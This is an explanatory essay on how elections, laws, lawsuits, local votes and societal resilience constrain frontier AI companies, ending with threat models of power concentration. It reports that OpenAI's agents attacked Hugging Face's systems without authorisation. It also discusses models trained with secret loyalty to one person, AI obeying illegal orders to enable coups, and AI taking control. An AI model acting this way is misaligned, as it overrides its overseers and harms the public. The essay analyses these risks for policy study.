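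Hashim's reading fits both Pew's list and an NBC exit poll better than Chow's does. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in the exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, which seems to support Chow. But about nine in ten called corruption a major factor, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). Voters could evidently name several factors, so the 56 per cent is compatible with AI being 11th on Pew's list.

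Candidates thought that opposing the technology industry could win votes. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a count quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown spent millions of dollars calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" (Axios, *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, 2026), and Husted lost.

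Three sets of campaign groups spent heavily on AI policy:

| Groups | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states' | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
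| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, by Gage's count, and groups that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million. The industry funded both sides, since Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit arm of Public First, which wanted stricter rules.

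The election results are weak evidence of what the spending achieved. Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with 11 defeats out of 11, but both groups targeted Husted, so only ten politicians lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine already had an 80 per cent chance of losing, there was a 13 per cent chance that all nine would lose without the groups' spending. Public First is a better test because it backed candidates in both parties. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered much more than the group's support.

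The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York that June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without electing an opponent of regulation. Its attack may still frighten other legislators, although its defeats in November probably reduced that effect.

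Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that television and digital advertisements from the two largest networks largely avoided AI, so most of this spending did not test voters' views on it.

### What the new Congress can do against a veto

On election night, Trump posted the word "VETO". If WilmerHale's count holds and Democrats all vote together, they will need this many Republicans from January:

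| Action | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a committee subpoena | At most a majority of the committee | 0 |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 |
| Pass most bills in the Senate | 60, to end debate | 5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 34 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 12 |

Democrats could pass a bill with the votes of a handful of Republican senators, but they would need many more to override a veto by Trump. They could also attach AI rules to a bill he wants, as senators have done with chip export controls.

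Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who opposed regulation. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers comprehensive legislation unlikely and expects hearings and subpoenas instead. Trump rejected robust regulation about two weeks after the election, which supports the firm's view, although he has changed his position before.

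Congress can investigate companies without the president's approval. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and whether the government's AI testing centre is still independent. Both firms sell advice on handling such inquiries, so they have a reason to predict many of them, but the incoming chairman of the House oversight committee has already told his targets to "lawyer up".

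A congressional subpoena might produce evidence that outsiders cannot get now, such as OpenAI's reasons for dismissing three safety researchers. But Morrison Foerster warns that subpoenas are hard to enforce and that committees usually negotiate. Committees may also put other matters ahead of catastrophic risk. The latest entry in the list of planned inquiries in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a promise by Hakeem Jeffries, the next speaker of the House, to investigate Nvidia and the Commerce Department for corruption.

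### State laws and the fight over pre-emption

Because Congress has passed no general AI safety law, states have written most of the American rules. A large state such as California can affect a company's conduct everywhere, since a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for one state. Companies can respond by weakening a state's bill, defeating its author in an election, or asking Congress to pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject (pre-emption).

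They have had some success in weakening bills. SB 53, California's second attempt, did not require the outside audits that the first did. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 only after negotiating changes, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Pre-emption has gone less well for the companies. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried other methods, including the order telling the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. The White House also pressed a Utah legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Fiefia responded by campaigning against AI industry money and promised to keep working on AI in the state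 Senate.

Pre-emption could weaken safety, depending on what replaces the state laws. A strict federal law would cover every developer in the country, but a weak one could remove the only binding rules that exist. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would pre-empt some state laws. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill that overrides fewer state laws. With 55 senators, Democrats can block any pre-emption bill they dislike, though they could not block a court ruling against a state law.

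Laws can be delayed after they pass. In July 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the technical standards they were supposed to follow were also late. The amendment kept the duties for developers of the most capable models and banned apps that make fake nude images. The amendment is therefore better evidence that companies can delay rules on everyday uses of AI than that they have escaped rules on catastrophic risk.

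### Lawsuits and attorneys general

A lawsuit can force a company to pay for harm and hand over documents, and it does not require electoral support. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books, though that is less than 2 per cent of what it raised when it went public.

Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected loss is at most 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. It has a financial reason to consider only a tenth of the risk. Hashim thinks Congress might consider strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness. That would make cases easier to win, but it would not fix this problem unless companies also had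 to carry enough insurance.

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a similar suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. The midterms may lead to more suits. Democrats took over the attorney general's office in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas, and the law firm Morrison Foerster expects attorneys general to use the findings of congressional committees.

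These suits played no part in OpenAI's restructuring, which the company had completed a year earlier. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over that deal because they supervise charities and OpenAI's parent was a non-profit, so they did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed. They got the company to leave the non-profit in control, and their agreements with it include oversight by a four-person safety committee, which the Associated Press reported can halt the release of a model.

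That is an unusually direct constraint on a frontier AI company, but it depended on OpenAI having started as a charity. Attorneys general have no similar power over Meta or Google, which were never charities. The committee's members also come from OpenAI's own board, so the attorneys general still rely on a few individuals to use the power.

### Local votes on data centres

Opposition to data centres has produced the clearest victories. Gage reports that people voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter. Perry, Ohio, imposed conditions on large companies that want tax breaks.

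Even before this wave, local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of data center projects between late March and June 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes. Most were delayed, and a company that eventually gets its permit loses time but not its whole investment.

If one town refuses a data centre, the company can try another. Suppose 20 towns are suitable and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 refuse is only 12 per cent, so the company will probably find a site. A statewide moratorium is much more effective because it blocks construction in every town in the state at once. Hashim expects the new Democratic governors of Georgia and Texas to limit construction, and he cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data centre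 capacity.

Companies may be able to overcome some of the opposition to data centres by making concessions. A poll reported in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) suggests that support for statewide moratoria weakens if companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. But Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* argues that data centres have become a proxy for wider anger about inequality and technology billionaires. People who object for that reason may still object if their electricity bills fall.

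### Customers and public consultation

Consumer choice is probably the weakest of these routes. A customer can easily compare two chatbots' answers, but she cannot check how secure their weights are or judge how likely a future model is to escape control. She also gets the product's benefits herself, while everyone shares the danger. In the ABC News poll, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society, yet 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. Some people must hold both views, and they have little reason to cancel a useful subscription.

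A company can also ask the public which principles its AI should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles, then trained a model on the result. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports about a 50% overlap between the public's principles and Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on nine social measures than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

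Abiri objects that the 79-page "constitution" Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 does not mention this experiment. He accepts that the company is sincere but argues that only public institutions can give such rules democratic authority. The experiment supports the narrower point that consultation is practical, but a company that consults the public voluntarily can still ignore the answers.

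### Whether pressure about jobs and bills restrains frontier AI

Americans worry about many things besides catastrophe. ABC News asked which consequences of AI's growth carried a high risk:

| Possible consequence | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappearing | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
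| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of the public is still a large share to see a high risk of extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as said so about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But candidates mostly campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's safety, and a politician can respond to all three without affecting frontier development. Age checks for chatbots, for example, don't stop a company from training a more dangerous model.

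Limits on data centres could slow that training, whatever people's reasons for wanting them. Suppose a company has 4 gigawatts of computing capacity and plans to add 4 more next year. If moratoria delay 45 per cent of the addition, it will have 6.2 gigawatts instead of 8. But if it had planned to use 2 gigawatts for research and training, it could still do so by serving fewer customers. Frontier work might then slow only after lower sales reduced the company's income, or not at all.

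A moratorium affects all the American developers that need new sites, which is an advantage over a pause by a single company. But Chinese developers can keep building, and American ones can look for sites abroad. A moratorium also restricts harmless uses of AI as much as dangerous ones, and does not require anyone to test a model or protect its weights.

Public anger could affect frontier companies more by electing people who already have plans to regulate them. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in November. So did Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator who sponsored what Curi calls the first comprehensive AI bill in the country. Voters concerned about their electricity bills helped give the two a majority, but any legislation they propose will still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

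## How a capable society reduces harm whatever the companies decide

Voters, courts and regulators may fail to stop a company from building a dangerous model, or a company abroad may build one anyway. A competent society can still limit the damage. Most of the people who do this work, such as hospital administrators, water engineers and volunteer programmers, have no say over what AI companies build.

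### From a capability to a disaster

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe how a capability turns into harm. A developer creates it and makes it available, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and wider damage follows. People can intervene before each step. For a cyberattack, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Link | What can break it | Who mostly controls it |
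|---|---|---|
| Access to the capability | Withholding the model, screening users, guarding the weights | The developer |
| Attempt | A high chance of detection and punishment | Police, courts, foreign governments |
| Success | Patched software, logins that need more than a password | Software maintainers, and technical staff at hospitals, banks and utilities |
| Spread | Separate networks, automatic shutdown of infected systems | The same staff, and regulators who set standards |
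| Recovery | Offline backups, manual operation, compensation | Utilities, hospitals, insurers, governments |

A developer's control over access also weakens with time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

Suppose 1,000 attackers a year would use a new model against hospitals, 10 per cent of them would get in, and each break-in would cost $2 million. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If the developer withholds the model for three months, until a rival releases a similar one, the damage that year falls to $150 million. If the hospitals instead halve both the chance of a break-in and its cost, the damage falls to $50 million. Most of that benefit lasts into the next year, but the hospitals may need the developer's three-month delay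 to prepare.

Attacks on American water systems in July 2026 tested the later links. Hackers attacked utilities in several states, and some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Officials suspected groups linked to Iran (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*). One Michigan township lost its remote monitoring in an attack that month but kept its water and sewers running (DysruptionHub, 2026, *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*). Elsewhere, ransomware, which locks up computers until the owner pays, spread from a water plant to local government systems. Paganini (2026) blames a security gap between the two networks in *Booba Ransomware Attack on Water Plant Reveals Monitoring Blind Spot*.

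AI is making attacks on critical infrastructure easier, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). But a town's ability to run its water pumps by hand doesn't depend on what AI companies decide. Small utilities often cannot prepare alone, so *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for hands-on help for them, stronger defences at large utilities, and federal support for both.

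### What Claude Mythos Preview found and who had to fix it

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026 but gave early access, through Project Glasswing, to companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said that no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that others would soon build similar ones.

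Within weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. Another flaw, in security software called wolfSSL that runs on billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine.

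Anthropic also scanned open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals on its public dashboard:

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
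| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, as some maintainers had asked, and some of those flaws may not be real. Even so, patching was now limited by how fast people could work, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Businesses fixing their own code with a weaker public model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

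Partial patching helps less than it seems to, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of letting an attacker in this year. The chance of a break-in is 63 per cent. Patching 12 of the flaws lowers it only to 59 per cent, and the hospital would have to patch 90 to lower it to 10 per cent.

Patrick Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, checked Anthropic's records about five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of one group of flaws as high or critical, but the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its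 totals after finding that many reports were duplicates (Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026)). The headline number of serious flaws is therefore probably too high, though Garrity still considers such models very useful for finding them.

The benefit depended on both Anthropic and the defenders. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders. But since Anthropic expected rivals to catch up soon, its choice mostly determined how long a head start defenders got. The head start helps little if maintainers ignore reports of flaws or organisations do not install the patches. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and distributing the patches, and that millions of organisations and developers were vulnerable.

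### The case for resilience over control

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument that this kind of work matters more than controlling a few developers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to use the product. Electric power took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive, because they first had to redesign their layouts. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. If AI spreads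 this slowly, institutions have time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the context to detect misuse. A request for a persuasive email, for example, looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The main defences therefore have to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers, staff training and checks on people who order dangerous materials.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against "nonproliferation", meaning policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands. If everyone's safety depends on a few companies guarding their models, one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat the whole policy. The paper favours resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm, which needs many separate defences. It concedes that some ways of building resilience, such as releasing model weights so that defenders can use them, would make a superintelligent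 AI harder to control if such an AI is possible.

### How the argument held up in 2026

The economic part of the argument has held up fairly well. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) replies to a critic who accepts that American growth was still about average and unemployment below 5 per cent. But the paper also points out that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse, so the argument there depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

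Kapoor and Narayanan think a capable society can reduce harm whatever the companies decide, and they cite a precedent. For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders have better access to their own systems. Mozilla's experience with Mythos fits this precedent well, but the open-source figures fit it less well because finding flaws became much faster than fixing them. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient" because schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and they think restricting access can gain only a few months.

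The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is harder to reconcile with their view. They had written that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it access to important decisions. OpenAI had not deployed these agents, and nobody had given them access to Hugging Face's systems. Better defences at Hugging Face would have helped, but so would better containment, which only OpenAI could provide.

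*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects do not show that later ones will be gradual too. It still says Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because stronger attackers make it more important not to slow down defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult. It requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, and they think decades of accumulating veto points have left the US government bad at this. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. They still prefer resilience, and would rather repair the competence they say the United States mostly lacks than choose a policy that doesn't need it.

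### Attempts to measure the capacity

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose judging a country by three things. For cyberattacks, the possible measures include:

- **Vulnerability:** how heavily the country relies on digital services, and how many attacks it suffers.
- **Coping capacity:** how many security professionals it has, and how quickly people install patches.
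- **Adaptive capacity:** how many new specialists it is training, and whether important industries follow security standards.

They applied the framework to Australia and found specific gaps, including too few government bodies that met core security requirements. They did not give the country an overall score, and without a standard for what counts as resilient enough, they could not say whether it was ready. They also left out loss of control over AI, because researchers had not yet defined what a society would need to cope with it.

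There is also little concrete evidence on how well most protective measures work against AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Spending on them is small. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. Hospitals and utilities also have some reason to free-ride on one another's security, though lenders may give them some incentive to improve their own. Analysts at the credit-rating agency Fitch said that resilience matters more than prevention for water and healthcare organisations to keep strong ratings (Geller, 2026, *Fitch explains how water, healthcare organizations can keep strong credit ratings*).

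AI companies also affect this capacity. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. A company can increase vulnerability by building agents into essential services, and increase coping capacity by giving customers tools to notice failures. Simons and colleagues also warn that talk of resilience can shift responsibility onto the people who have to live with a product. A water company, for example, did not choose to face better-equipped hackers, and may reasonably question whether it should pay for the extra security.

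### What an effective outside check needs

A regulator can strengthen several links in the chain, for example by making utilities separate their networks or by stopping the release of a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the people who check a decision need information, authority, independence and time:

| Condition | In practice | A failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Access to evidence that the company might prefer to keep | The checker approves what it cannot see |
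| Authority | A series of stronger steps, ending in the power to stop something | An evaluator warns and the company goes ahead |
| Independence | Separate managers, money and technical judgement | The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people |
| Time | A finished review before the decision becomes irreversible | A report arrives after the model's release |

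Outside evaluators at AI companies mostly lack the authority that bank supervisors have. But supervisors don't always use theirs fully. Switzerland's supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, yet it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Even a well-designed check depends on someone being willing to use it, so individuals still matter.

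### Harms that a society cannot absorb

Resilience works best when a society can survive the first failure and learn from it. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but patients may die while the records are unavailable. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, society could not recover. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that someone has to be able to stop an irreversible decision beforehand. They also cite a UN panel's warning that containing the OpenAI agents gives no assurance that people could contain more capable ones.

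Some harms may also happen faster than anyone can respond. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found, and an attack can finish much sooner. More capable AI could leave even less time to respond. Biological attacks may be worse, since one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that attackers already have the advantage. If so, early barriers such as screening orders for synthetic DNA matter more than hospital beds, although both would save lives.

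A society that copes well may also accept larger risks. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model can be acceptable in a resilient society and unacceptable in a fragile one. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a country with strong cyber defences might give a model's hacking abilities lower priority. This is reasonable up to a point, but the added risk can cancel the whole benefit of stronger defences. Suppose better defences cut the share of attacks that cause serious damage from 10 to 4 per cent, and officials therefore allow models that raise the number of attacks from 100 to 300. Serious incidents would then rise from 10 to 12.

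Handling small failures is still useful practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents the work on cyberthreats after Mythos as preparation for the next generations of such threats. But a country that has restored one town's water ten times may still be unable to restore every town's water at once, because every town would need the same engineers.

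## How faster AI and automated labour could weaken the checks on a few people

AI could weaken two limits on a leader's power. Regulators, courts and software maintainers need time to respond to a danger, and if AI speeds up AI research enough, company heads may make irreversible decisions before anyone outside the company can react. Presidents and chief executives also need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. If AI does the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader may no longer need their cooperation.

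### How much AI has sped up AI research

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, the models' scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months.

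That figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the models may have improved more slowly at messier work.

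METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, for example, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. The evaluators are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and they see no obvious bottleneck over the next year. A bottleneck could still appear if, for example, people have to do half of all research work at their old speed, because research could then at most double in speed, however fast AI did the other half.

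*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Amodei called for slower progress in the middle of those 11 weeks. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) argues that people should ignore what AI companies say about risk, because the companies have kept speeding up since their heads signed a public warning in 2023. In Anthropic's case, the timing is weak evidence of insincerity, since its main delay came after the evaluators had left. But outside measurement lets people compare what a company says with how fast it develops AI.

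### How long institutions take

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of progress happening in a decade. If events sped up tenfold while people negotiated at their usual speed, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had about 31 hours to resolve the 13-day Cuban missile crisis.

The present speed-up is much smaller, but American institutions are slow. This table shows how much AI progress, in months at the rate before October 2025, would happen while each of them acted:

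| Process | Months it takes | Progress at 1.9 times the old rate | Progress at a hypothetical 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House restricts Mythos | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Outsiders publish a review of Anthropic's July models | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Officials design and issue the first chip controls | 20 | 38 | 100 |
| California's safety law, from first bill to taking effect | 23 | 44 | 115 |
| Time between congressional elections | 24 | 46 | 120 |

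The outside review in the second row is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months later.

At any of these speeds, a president can act long before a legislature can. Legislatures and elections restrain both heads of government and company heads, so faster AI would give more power to both.

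An election may not come in time. If AI went from matching human researchers to far exceeding them in eight months, there would be only a one in three chance of a congressional election in that period, because those elections are 24 months apart. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that for this reason elections could continue but have little influence.

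The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* found that only 5 per cent of foreign policy experts expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI by 2035. More than 70 per cent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These are opinions, and the same experts split almost evenly on whether only a few actors would still be able to build frontier AI.

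### When one company pulls ahead

Faster research could also turn a small lead into a large one. If a measure of capability doubles every year, a company three months ahead of its closest rival scores 19 per cent higher. If research sped up until the score doubled every month, the same three-month lead would make the company's score eight times its rival's.

Cotra fears that police forces and armies would then have to rely on the leading company, because weaker AI could not protect them from the company's systems. The company could train its AI to obey its chief executive instead of the officials using it. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military.

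This would take far more acceleration than Anthropic has seen. At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead is worth less than six months of earlier progress. The government might also step in first. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that officials were more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and that the executive branch would then control what values the companies train into their AI. Nationalisation would prevent a company from overpowering the state, but it would give a president the same power.

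### When AI replaces people who could refuse

80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to convince many people that it is acceptable.

The need for many participants protects societies against coups, because any of them could expose the plot. Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that the plot stays secret is about 8 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only five officers have to know, that chance rises to 77 per cent.

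Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) and identify three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** An army or government might replace people with AI that obeys whoever is in charge, even when the order is illegal. A head of state could then stage a coup without persuading any soldiers.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it appears to work normally for its users. The model could pass this loyalty on to later systems that it helps to build, including military ones.
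- **Exclusive access.** A few people might be the only ones with AI that is good enough at strategy, weapons design or hacking to help them seize power. Automated research makes this more likely if it puts one developer far ahead.

A president could most easily exploit the first of these risks, since he already commands the army. Company heads are better placed to exploit the other two.

Copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse the same order. A plot that relies on 50 officers has many partly separate chances to fail, because any of them might refuse. Replacing them with 50 copies of one model would leave little more than one such chance. But this uniformity could also make AI safer than people, because if every copy reliably refuses to help overthrow a constitution, a plotter cannot find a more willing one.

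No event so far has directly tested this argument. 80,000 Hours accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and hopes that armies will be careful with autonomous weapons. But fear of a rival could make armies rush, and a few battalions have been enough to seize power in the past when other forces agreed not to intervene.

### Forethought's estimates

Hadshar works at Forethought, a research organisation that has produced much of the writing on this subject. In November 2026, its newsletter published probabilities for the main ways a tiny group could take control. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

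The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both conditions hold, that case adds 11 or 12 percentage points to the overall risk. If AI does not do what people intend, the main danger may be that it takes control itself.

Heads of government are involved in more than half of the 23 per cent. The most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of democracies in AI, or an elected leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader add up to about 8 per cent.

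These figures are mostly judgement. According to nonplus, the ranges are wide and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model, which is itself based on more detailed gut estimates. Small changes in these estimates have a large effect on the result. A three-step route has a 12.5 per cent chance if each step is 50 per cent likely, and nearly 22 per cent if each is 60 per cent likely.

The ranking of the routes is more useful than the totals because others can check the reasoning behind it. nonplus considers company leaders less dangerous mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The events of 2026 support the claim that governments have the means, since officials cut off public access to two of Anthropic's models without a new law.

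The first part is less certain. A company can hide how capable its unreleased models are, and even evaluators Anthropic invited in could not publish most of their best evidence. The government would also lose the means to stop a company if its police and army came to depend on that company's AI. So the low figure for company leaders is reasonable only if the government notices the danger before it depends on the company.

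No comparable authority stands above a head of government. Courts and legislatures can resist one, but they act slowly. Subordinates can refuse orders quickly, but AI might replace them.

### A future in which nobody decides

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a coup or a sudden leap in AI. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because both the economy and the state need their work. Pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

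If AI becomes better and cheaper at almost every job, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that does not. Workers then lose their wages and much of their power as strikers and customers. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

The state also loses a reason to keep its citizens content. If a government gets $70 of every $100 of tax from wages and household spending, a strike that halves both would cost it $35. Once automation has cut that share to $10 of every $100, the same strike would cost it $5.

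People might stay comfortable for a long time on benefits or investments. But in the worst case Kulveit and colleagues consider, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

This argument challenges both the decisive-actor view and the society-wide view. There may be no decisive actor, because a president or chief executive who insists on human control is as replaceable as a cautious company head in a race. Society-wide competence also shrinks, because people stop learning skills they expect AI to take over.

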